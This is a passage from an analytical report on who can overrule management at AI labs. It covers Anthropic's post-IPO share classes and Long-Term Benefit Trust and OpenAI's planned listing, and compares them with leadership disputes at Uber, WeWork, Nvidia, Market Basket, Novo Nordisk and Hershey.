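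If the committee halted a model, employees would have less reason to leave together than they did when the directors fired Altman, because the chief executive would remain in place. The halt might still reduce the value of their shares.

### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. The listing would not by itself give new shareholders a vote on the board. The Foundation could keep appointing every director while holding a minority of the shares, much as founders do at other companies. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive the listing. The company would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N rights, but the public can't read the contract, so the contract deserves more attention.

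A stock market listing would partly address Aprill's complaint about secrecy. OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus and regular reports, and investors would expect these to disclose who can stop its main product. OpenAI would probably also have to disclose a halt to any model that was important enough to its revenue.

If OpenAI went public, far more shareholders could sue over how its directors balance profit against the mission, as is true of any public benefit corporation. Directors who had halted a model for safety reasons would have a good defense, because the company's charter forbids them to consider shareholders' finances in such decisions. The share price would be harder to ignore. Nobody now learns how much a halt has reduced OpenAI's value until the next funding round, but after a listing, employees and directors would see the loss the same day, and those who owned shares would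 know how much the committee's decision had cost them.

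## Who can overrule Anthropic's management today?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the offering at a record $81.3 billion, with another $26 billion from a private sale of stock. The new shareholders got almost no power over management. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect four of the seven directors. The trustees can't run the company themselves, so in most matters they can overrule management only through those four directors.

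### How the Trust got its majority

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 to give directors a reason to balance shareholders' returns against the public interest when the company's decisions might have consequences far beyond it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement described it as a novel way to govern an AI company. The Trust would begin with little power over the board and gain seats over time.

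AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the company's charter gave the Trust the right to elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three of five from that November. The Trust chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It added Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026, by which time it was entitled to four of seven seats. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, about 17 months after it had gained the right to a majority.

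The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors on each side, and his seat was still empty in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, Dario Amodei had the deciding vote in most disputes on a board that the Trust was supposed to control.

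The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei is joining that committee. Management will therefore know in advance whom the trustees want, but notice alone doesn't give it a veto.

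At least nine people have held the Trust's five seats in three years. Anthropic announced the departure of Zachary Robinson, an original trustee, together with the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Cuéllar was no longer among the trustees Lichtenberg listed in October, when four seats were filled and the fifth was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah is the only original trustee left. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, now serves on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and none of the four current trustees has experience of AI safety research comparable to his.

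### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's charter separates the right to profits from the right to vote, and splits the votes among several groups.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
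| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, have no vote on general matters, though they owned about 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of the company after the listing. Anthropic put Class N shares worth about 5 percent of the company into its own charitable fund.

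Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledges to give away 80 percent, they will own about 2 percent but still hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, outside investors with preferred stock elected one of those three directors, but the founders now control that seat.

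The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the votes attached to Class F split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. For example, if the founders are divided on a proposal that 60 percent of Class A votes favor, Class F also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60 percent. A split among the founders would therefore let ordinary shareholders decide the outcome, which they otherwise can't do.

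Four of the seven founders can now direct the Class F vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the rule as requiring a majority of the continuing founders, so if only three remained, two people could control most shareholder votes at a company worth more than $1 trillion. Class F disappears once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, and the Trust would still elect the other four. But the whole board would be divided into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so an investor who bought a majority of the votes would have to wait to replace the three directors elected by Class A.

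### Which votes can change or end the Trust?

From the start, provisions that Anthropic called "failsafe" let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the threshold before November 2025 as 75 percent of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. Another route depended on majorities of the founders' shares and preferred stock, so founders with their main investors' support might not have needed 75 percent.

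By September 2026, the charter contained no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. As loops explains, they could convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the trustees' consent and a supermajority in each of several classes. Any power to dissolve the Trust without the trustees' consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

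Anthropic made the trust agreement public with its October filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can now overrule the Trust with the employees' support. The employees' votes would come from Class E, a share class created for the listing. Anthropic confirms on the cover of its prospectus that Class E excludes the co-founders and votes "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. An earlier Reuters story, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described the employees' planned role as breaking ties on some corporate issues.

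This fits Mowshowitz's interpretation, since it makes sense to keep the founders out of the second group if they need its consent to change the Trust. But the cover does not list the limited matters, and Mowshowitz states the conclusion in one sentence, without specifying what percentage of Class E votes the founders would need, whether Class A holders would vote too or whether the trustees could delay the change. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change and says several parties would have to agree, which may mean more than two.

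The founders almost certainly can't override the Trust alone. Under Delaware law, a board normally has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and a class of shares votes separately on any change that would harm its special rights. The Trust elects most of the board and owns the only Class T share. An override would therefore require a clause in the trust agreement or an exception that Anthropic wrote into the charter in advance.

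If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trustees has moved from investors to insiders. Under the old thresholds, trustees who cost investors a lot of money had reason to fear a stockholder vote. Investors now can't reach a majority on general matters without the founders, so trustees have more reason to worry about making a decision that unites the founders and staff against them.

### Four decisions under these rules

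The table assumes that all seven board seats are filled and that Mowshowitz is right about Class E.

| Decision | Who can start it | Who can block it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the chief executive | Any director; the trustees can replace their own directors if those refuse | Any four directors | Who must approve one of the Trust's four directors |
| Halting a model release | The chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer, or a board majority; in one situation, the trustees | A board majority, except where the trustees' approval is required | Whether every release has to go to the board |
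| Selling the company | The board | Any four directors, or the founders through Class F | Whether a license combined with mass hiring counts as a sale |
| Abolishing the Trust | The trustees and other shareholders by agreement, or the founders and employees without it | The trustees in the first case, the employees in the second | How many votes each group must supply |

Removing Amodei would require the votes of all four of the Trust's directors, or fewer if a director on the founders' side agreed. The trustees could replace reluctant directors, but that would take time and reveal their plan. The Trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it appears, because one of the four requires additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or management, the trustees can count on only three directors, one short of a majority.

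If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, he might still remain a director, because Anthropic's founders could keep him in one of their three board seats. He would then attend the meetings at which the directors chose his successor. He and six old colleagues would also still control most shareholder votes. At OpenAI, Sam Altman lost his board seat along with his job and had to bargain from outside.

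The trustees have much less influence over a model's release. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the procedure. A team at Anthropic first tests what the model could do for a cyberattacker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the company's safety policy, then decide whether the company's risk assessment and plans for the model are adequate. The board's safety and risk committee only helps oversee this work. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen an explicit requirement that management defer to the board on a release. The board could still order a halt, since Delaware law puts directors in charge of the business, but it would have difficulty finding out in time that one was needed.

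As an exception, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report when Anthropic wants to proceed largely because other companies' models already pose similar dangers and its own would add relatively little. A lab that is behind its competitors is quite likely to make this argument, so the exception could give the trustees a direct veto when they most need one. But management prepares the report and may be able to justify proceeding on other grounds. Anthropic can also change the rule without a shareholder vote, because it is part of a company policy.

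Sharma suggests that a company work out what a 90-day delay would cost before each launch, so that it knows in advance whether it can afford one. Anthropic could afford one. Even if a halt stopped all its sales for 90 days, it would lose about $17 billion in sales at its third-quarter rate. It had nearly eight times that in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it estimates that it kept another $117 billion from the November share sales. Its computing bills would continue, but directors could hardly claim that a three-month delay would ruin the company. They would probably worry more about the fall in its share price.

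A sale of Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the founders, so either the Trust's directors or the holders of Class F can refuse it. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9 percent of the general vote. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could also turn down a high price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors lacked that freedom when Elon Musk made his generous offer, even if they distrusted him.

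Anthropic's charter before the listing also addressed part of the problem seen at Inflection and Windsurf, where a buyer took the technology and the staff and left the company behind. It required Anthropic to warn the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, so the trustees would hear of a license deal early enough to act through their directors. It's unclear whether the requirement would apply if a rival only hired most of the researchers.

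### Is the Trust a real check?

The strongest evidence that the Trust can overrule management is its power over the board. The trustees own no stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors and can remove the directors they elected. Outside shareholders can't vote the trustees out. If Anthropic's directors gave way under pressure, the trustees could appoint others. OpenAI had no such body above its directors in 2023, so their decision was lost if they gave way. A trustee such as Bernanke also has an established reputation and little need for Anthropic's goodwill.

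AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement, which answers the complaint about secrecy, but there is no public case of the Trust or its directors stopping something management wanted. The US government, through its June 2026 order, is the only party known to have forced Anthropic to withdraw a model.

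The Trust probably didn't expect to overrule management soon, since it waited 17 months to take the board majority it was entitled to and left a seat empty for months when the chief executive could break ties. During that time, it could control the board only if it found another director before management acted. These delays don't prove that the Trust is powerless, because the trustees may have trusted Amodei or struggled to find qualified people without conflicts of interest.

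Frazier calls the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the company's mission or produced overseers who think as the founders do. The founders' influence should fade as trustees choose their own successors, although Shah has been a trustee from the start. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The current trustees' backgrounds support this view. Their expertise in health, security, finance and physics would be useful in judging a chief executive or a takeover bid, but they would probably need help to judge whether a safety test had missed something. Evaluators from METR, who have had employee-like access to Anthropic since October, might provide some of that help.

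Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of the voting power for at least a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares owned by trustees. About a third of the company is in non-voting shares, so a large enough stake would have cost roughly $90 billion at the $83 offering price. Investors who first bought shares in the listing cannot qualify before November 2027. By contrast, shareholders with as little as $2 million of stock can sue over how the directors balance profit against the company's public purpose.

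The trustees can also enforce the agreement, as can Anthropic and the founders' company. But if management ignored the trustees, Anthropic and the founders would probably be on the other side of the dispute. The trustees might then have to bring the case themselves, which would be easier if they had money and lawyers that management could not cut off.

The Trust seems most useful against outsiders, because investors and bidders have no obvious way to get around it. Its usefulness against management depends on all four of its seats being filled and on a quick response. If the founders act together against it, its protection may depend on whether employees would refuse to help them overrule it.

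### What if the staff threatened to leave?

If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most employees threatened to resign unless he returned, the dispute would at first resemble OpenAI's crisis. A competitor or one of Anthropic's cloud providers might offer the staff jobs, and every employee would see the cost of the dispute in the share price within minutes.

The trustees would be better placed to resist than OpenAI's directors were, because they hold no shares and don't need the staff's cooperation to keep their positions. But if two or three Trust directors resigned under pressure, the founders' three directors would outnumber the remaining Trust directors until the trustees filled the seats. Judging by 2026, that could take months. To avoid that delay, the trustees would need replacements who had already agreed to serve.

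Class E could matter more than any of this. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023, so they could only threaten to leave, which would have required some sacrifice. If Anthropic's founders and employees can together override the Trust, the people most likely to oppose Amodei's dismissal have the legal power to reverse it. An employee who would never give up a salary and unvested shares for Amodei's sake might readily vote for him. A threat to do so would be far more credible than the one OpenAI's staff made, because Anthropic's employees could carry it out and keep their jobs.

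Class E could also protect the Trust. Suppose the directors halted a model that the safety team considered dangerous, and the founders responded by trying to weaken the Trust. Employees could refuse to vote for the change without having to resign or speak to the press. Many might, since some already fear that the company's strongest models are too unsafe to release. But a halt would lower the value of their shares, and the founders asking for their votes would also decide their pay and promotion. Management also influences who can vote in Class E, because it hires and dismisses employees.

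Much therefore depends on how the vote works. A secret ballot with one vote per person would protect cautious employees more than an open vote weighted by seniority or shares. If the founders needed only a bare majority of the votes cast, they could remove the trustees while most of the staff abstained. Requiring the approval of two thirds of all employees would make the staff a serious obstacle, even in a company where nearly everyone likes the founders.

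## What do leadership fights at other companies show?

Boards and investors at other companies have permanently removed chief executives, sometimes founders with far more votes than Sam Altman had at OpenAI. No frontier lab's board has publicly removed a chief executive and made the removal last.

### Uber and WeWork: founders with votes who needed money

Travis Kalanick co-founded Uber, the ride-hailing company, and ran it until June 2017. That year a former engineer published an account of sexual harassment at Uber, and Waymo, Google's sister company, sued it over self-driving technology. On June 20, while Kalanick was on leave, five investors including the venture firm Benchmark sent him a letter demanding his immediate resignation. The New York Times reported that the five had about 40 percent of the votes. Kalanick had about 16 percent, according to a complaint Benchmark later filed,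 but other early holders of shares with ten votes each might have sided with him. He also had the right to fill three extra board seats. The investors could not be sure of winning a vote, but he resigned within hours of receiving the letter.

Uber had about $7.2 billion in cash and had lost roughly $700 million in the first quarter, so at that rate it could have lasted two and a half years. But it would have struggled to raise money on good terms, or to go public, while some of its biggest shareholders were demanding a new chief executive. Kalanick also had a personal reason not to fight, because his mother had died in a boating accident less than a month earlier. In his resignation statement he mentioned the difficult moment in his life. The investors may therefore have had less leverage than his resignation suggests.

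More than 1,000 of Uber's roughly 14,000 employees signed a petition for Travis Kalanick's return. They had no joint offer from another employer. By the end of August, Uber had hired Dara Khosrowshahi from the travel company Expedia as chief executive.

Removing Kalanick as chief executive took a day, but limiting his power on the board took another six months and a large investment from SoftBank. He had kept his shares, a board seat and the right to fill two more. In September he filled both without consulting the other directors. One of his appointees was Ursula Burns, whom Satya Nadella would propose for OpenAI's board six years later. Benchmark had already sued to cancel the seats. SoftBank's investment in Uber, which closed in January 2018, ended the dispute. Uber moved to one vote per share, Benchmark dropped its lawsuit, and Kalanick sold almost a third of his stake for about $1.4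 billion.

Adam Neumann's position at WeWork, which rented out shared offices, looked much safer. When the company filed to go public in August 2019, his shares carried 20 votes each and gave him a majority of the vote. Investors disliked the company's losses and his control, and the valuation under discussion fell from $47 billion to little more than $10 billion. WeWork had arranged a $6 billion bank loan, but the banks would lend only if the company raised at least $3 billion from the listing. Without the listing, it would run out of money within weeks.

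Neumann could have replaced the directors who wanted him gone, but he could not make anyone finance the company afterwards. He also owed several banks about $380 million, borrowed against his own shares, so the company's collapse would have ruined him too. On September 24 he resigned as chief executive and agreed to cut his votes to three per share.

SoftBank, already WeWork's largest investor, then offered a rescue in October that valued the company at about $8 billion. Neumann had to give up his voting control and his board seat. In return, he could sell up to $970 million of stock and would get a $185 million consulting fee and a $500 million credit line, mainly to repay his banks. Press reports put the total at $1.7 billion, but only the fee was clearly a payment for leaving, since he was giving up shares for the $970 million and had to repay the loan. SoftBank backed out of the share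 purchase in 2020, and after a lawsuit Neumann sold about half as much as planned. His votes had still been worth money, even though WeWork could not afford severance pay for the staff it wanted to lay off. SoftBank could have let WeWork fail, but it had already invested billions and preferred to pay him.

### Jensen Huang's eleven days away from Nvidia

Jensen Huang had far fewer votes than Kalanick or Neumann, but he got his job back. He co-founded Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and had led it for 33 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* that Huang owned less than 4 percent of the company and had no supervoting shares, so he could not decide who sat on the board.

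On Sunday, November 8, 2026, Nvidia announced an independent investigation, citing reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang. The reports concerned his affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying. The suspicion has not been confirmed, and President Trump later said he did not know that she was a spy. Huang apologized to staff in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company* for being unfaithful to his wife. The board initially said it was still confident in him. In *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had neither a board chair nor a chief compliance officer when the inquiry began.

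On Wednesday The New York Times reported that Huang had a second relationship, with an executive who worked directly under him. Huang resigned on Thursday. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reports that the board had been preparing to oust him, so his resignation was probably not entirely voluntary. Nvidia made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, named the director Harvey Jones as its first chair and began a search for a permanent successor. A few days later, Whitehead and Nash (2026), in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, argued that the board's intervention might end an era in corporate governance, especially for frontier AI companies, and that era did end a week later.

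Supporters had started a petition the day after Huang resigned. It asked the board to bring him back while the investigation continued, unless there was "compelling evidence" that his departure was best for Nvidia (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback*). Elon Musk signed it. *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (Evertiq, 2026) reported more than 150,000 signatures by November 15. The organizers said over 7,500 came from current employees, but nobody could verify this. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) reported that an internal post had also drawn more than 1,600 comments urging his return. But on November 17 Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang.

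Over the next five days, Nvidia's shares fell sharply and pulled the market down, and Trump went from saying he would not mind Huang's return to demanding it. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) relays a Semafor report that Trump phoned into a board meeting to argue for Huang. The directors voted unanimously that Sunday evening to reinstate Huang, according to *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026). The shares rose 31.5 percent the next day, according to *Jensen Huang’s stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (CNA, 2026).

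| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Nvidia, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's votes | None for electing directors | About 3.6% of the shares, with one vote each |
| How he left | Four of six directors fired him | He resigned while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him |
| Who took over | Two interim chiefs in three days | The chief financial officer, for all eleven days |
| Staff response | More than 90% threatened to quit | At least 7,500 signatures, by the organizers' count, asking for his return |
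| Main outside pressure | Microsoft's job offers | The share price and the US president |
| Board afterwards | Three of the four directors who fired him left, and he did not get his seat back at first | No director left immediately, and he got his seat back at once |

Nvidia's staff seem to have mattered less than OpenAI's. Nvidia reported about 36,000 employees in early 2025, so the 7,500 claimed signatures, even if all were real, represented about a fifth of the workforce. Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) gave a higher count on November 20. The signers asked for Huang's return but did not publicly threaten to leave together, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit* describes one resignation. The board turned Huang down after most of the signatures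 had arrived, which also suggests that the petition was not enough.

Trump's influence is harder to separate from the market's. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do". *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he answered "Probably so" when asked whether the falling share price had contributed to his push. The directors could see the same price, and many of their shareholders presumably wanted Huang back. If the directors had refused, Huang might also have been able to nominate candidates for the board. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026) relays a Reuters report that his stake, 3.58 percent in March, might have met the ownership test for putting candidates on the company's own ballot.

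Trump could offer Nvidia's board an assurance that no shareholder could, that Huang posed no national security risk. Nvidia said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident of this. The directors could not check an intelligence suspicion themselves, but the assurance they accepted came from the same administration that was pressing them to rehire Huang, and the FBI was still investigating. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) describes officials spending a weekend on strategy before offering those assurances. Nvidia also depends on the government for permission to sell advanced chips to China. There is no public evidence that Trump threatened to use that power, but the directors must have been aware of it.

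Critics mostly blamed the board. In *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026), governance experts said that rehiring Huang left the directors almost powerless to hold him to account. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points to long tenures, with three of the ten directors serving since 1993 and a fourth since 1997. But long tenure does not explain the reversal very well, since the same ten people had accepted Huang's resignation and refused to take him back.

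The board kept some oversight. Jones is still chair, the investigation continues under outside lawyers, and a new committee of independent directors oversees export controls. Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes could make it harder for Huang to hide a problem. But if the investigators find something serious, the directors will have to decide again whether to remove him, and everyone now knows how the market and the White House reacted last time. The directors could have refused to reinstate him, but their shareholders would have borne most of the cost. The analyst Dan Ives, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, overstates this pressure when he says that the board "knew it had no choice".

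### Why Market Basket's workers won in 2014 and not in 2025

Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, has removed the same chief executive twice. In June 2014 the board dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, whose family owns the company. His cousin and rival, Arthur S. Demoulas, led the side of the family with 50.5 percent of the shares. Employees feared that the new managers would raise prices, cut profit sharing or sell the chain. Drivers and warehouse workers stopped deliveries, and fresh food disappeared from the shelves. Customers shopped elsewhere and taped their receipts to Market Basket's windows. Sales at many stores fell by around 90 percent.

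The roughly 25,000 workers had no union, and no rival employer was ready to hire them all. They had already stopped the deliveries, so they did not have to threaten anything. Many were willing to lose pay for a boss they trusted, and managers joined them. The simple model of the engineers' threat implies that a threat from these workers would not have been credible, because they had a lot to lose by leaving. Loyalty and anger evidently made up for their poor job prospects elsewhere, at least for the six weeks the protest lasted.

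The revolt left the majority's legal rights intact but made them much less valuable to own. At the end of August, Arthur T. agreed to pay more than $1.5 billion for the rival side's 50.5 percent stake, and he returned that night. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire had helped with the talks.

The purchase also made his second removal possible. Arthur T. ended up with about 28 percent of the company, and his three sisters together held about 60 percent. By 2025 he had fallen out with them over succession and over how much the board could supervise him. In May the board suspended him, two of his children and several executives, alleging that he was planning another work stoppage, which he denied. The board fired him in September, after mediation failed, and asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to confirm the removal was valid. Some employees and customers protested, but the stores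 stayed open and stocked.

Having learned from 2014, the board suspended the people best placed to organize a stoppage before it dismissed Arthur T., which gave it more than three months to see whether anyone would walk out. It also promised to keep the low prices, bonuses and profit sharing, so employees had less to fear from his departure. A walkout was also less likely to succeed, because the majority owners had been willing to sell at the right price in 2014, but in 2025 the sisters wanted to keep the company and supervise whoever ran it. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, because they all occurred together. Workers may also have been tired of the family's quarrels or, after eleven years, less attached to Arthur T.

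### Foundations with three quarters of the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, through a holding company. The foundation owns about 28 percent of the shares by value but has about 77 percent of the votes, and its statutes prevent it from selling the shares that carry most of those votes. By spring 2025 Novo Nordisk's stock had lost more than half its value in under a year as its American competitor Eli Lilly gained ground. In May the company announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, only its fifth chief executive in about a century, would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk until 2016, began attending board meetings as an observer.

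The foundation then wanted to replace much of the board. The chair, Helge Lund, and the other independent directors proposed adding some new members but keeping some existing ones for continuity. They could not agree with the foundation, and in October all seven announced they would leave. On November 14, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and a smaller group of new directors. The directors elected by employees stayed, as did the head of the foundation's holding company.

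This was one of the clearest victories of any foundation over a board, and there was almost no fight. Lund and his colleagues knew they would lose a vote. They had no large group of staff ready to leave with them, and Novo Nordisk's patents and factories did not depend on them. The foundation also had an experienced replacement, Sørensen. The drawback is that Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the company it is supposed to supervise, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI.

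The trustees who controlled Hershey, the American chocolate maker, had most of the votes but dropped their plan to sell the company after local protests and a court challenge. Milton Hershey had left his fortune to a trust for a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust held about 31 percent of the company's shares and 77 percent of its votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock, so the trustees decided to sell. Workers, residents and former pupils protested that a buyer would close factories and ruin the town. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. A local judge temporarily blocked it in early September, and two weeks later the trustees voted 10–7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

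In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, part of which belonged to the school. After adjusting for market movements, they find that Hershey's shares rose more than 25 percent on news of the sale and fell nearly 12 percent when the trustees abandoned it. Share prices leave out what workers and the town would have lost from a sale, so the estimate does not show that Fisher was wrong on balance. But the trust existed for the children, and he intervened largely on behalf of the town. An attorney general may protect local jobs and voters more eagerly than a charity's stated purpose. California's attorney general likewise secured a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state.

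The two outcomes differed largely because the decisions were of different kinds. Replacing directors is an ordinary use of votes, and a later meeting can undo it. Selling the company would have permanently ended the trust's control, and an outside official had legal grounds to intervene. The OpenAI Foundation is probably also less open to outside challenge when it changes the company's board than when it gives up control.

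Researchers know a fair amount about foundation ownership because it is common in Denmark, where foundations also control Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) finds that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. Earlier studies found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors, which is surprising because nobody at the foundation gets rich if the company does well. But founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful, which could partly explain why these companies last longer. Replacing managers less often could reflect either patience or weak supervision.

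Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies using data from 2003 to 2008. They found that companies were more profitable when their management was more separate from the foundation's. They argue that directors who are not involved in running a company can judge its results more objectively. By that standard, OpenAI is badly arranged, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. However, nobody has tested whether this separation also makes a foundation better at stopping a dangerous product.

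### What helps a removal last

We can't estimate from these few famous cases how often removals fail, but we can compare the fights boards won with those they lost.

When a leader's removal lasted, the people with most of the votes usually supported it and did not want to sell, as at Novo Nordisk and at Market Basket in 2025. Nvidia's shares were widely held, and a falling price was the only quick measure of shareholders' opinion. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no owner above them to support their decision. Votes mattered less at Uber and WeWork, where investors had similar influence through their money.

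Each company that stood by its decision also had someone to take over, but so did Nvidia. Kress had been its chief financial officer for 13 years and, unlike Mira Murati, did not publicly push for her predecessor's return. A capable stand-in may keep a company running without convincing investors that it will do as well as before.

Money helped remove the founders of Uber and WeWork because they owned a lot of stock and could leave richer than if their companies had failed. OpenAI's board could not have bought Altman out this way because he had no direct stake in the company. Anthropic's founders own large stakes but have promised to give most of that wealth away, so a generous price might not tempt them much either.

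The boards that lost faced someone who could do damage faster than they could repair it. A supermarket's milk and vegetables spoil within days, and Microsoft's job offers were open over a weekend. Nvidia's products and orders would have lasted for months without Huang, but its share price would have fallen right away.

### How much does a lab resemble these companies?

A drug company is the weakest comparison to an AI lab. If half of Novo Nordisk's scientists resigned, its patents would still stop competitors from copying its medicines, and its factories would keep making them. A lab also keeps its models when staff leave, but a model loses its lead much sooner than a patent expires. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, so a lab that stopped developing models for half a year could fall well behind. So a foundation that controls a lab has less time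 to rebuild after a walkout than the Novo Nordisk Foundation would have had.

Nvidia is a closer comparison, because it also depends on scarce engineers and belongs to the same industry. But it has much more to fall back on, since customers have written years of software for its chips and other companies manufacture them. Some customers were more worried by the scandal than by Huang's absence. Before the resignation's effects were known, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that at least one had held off on a purchase because of the investigation. With those advantages, Nvidia should have been able to survive a change of chief executive, yet its board gave way in eleven days. A listed lab whose board removed a popular founder would face the same market with fewer such advantages, and its engineers could more easily take their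 skills to a competitor.

Market Basket resembled an AI lab in that its workers were loyal to one man and could stop the business within days, because it had little stock to sell. But they could not take the supermarket with them to a rival, so any settlement had to include the owners of the stores. Researchers who leave a lab together can rebuild much of it elsewhere if someone supplies the computing. Market Basket's majority owners received more than $1.5 billion for selling their stake. A lab's owners in the same position might get less, because the buyer could already have hired the staff.

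## What do bank crises show about outside authority over a company?

A bank supervisor can force out a company's leaders without owning a share in it. If the bank is failing, the authorities can take it over and keep it running under someone else. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop Anthropic from selling a model, but no one has a procedure for taking over an AI lab.

### What bank supervisors have that other regulators lack

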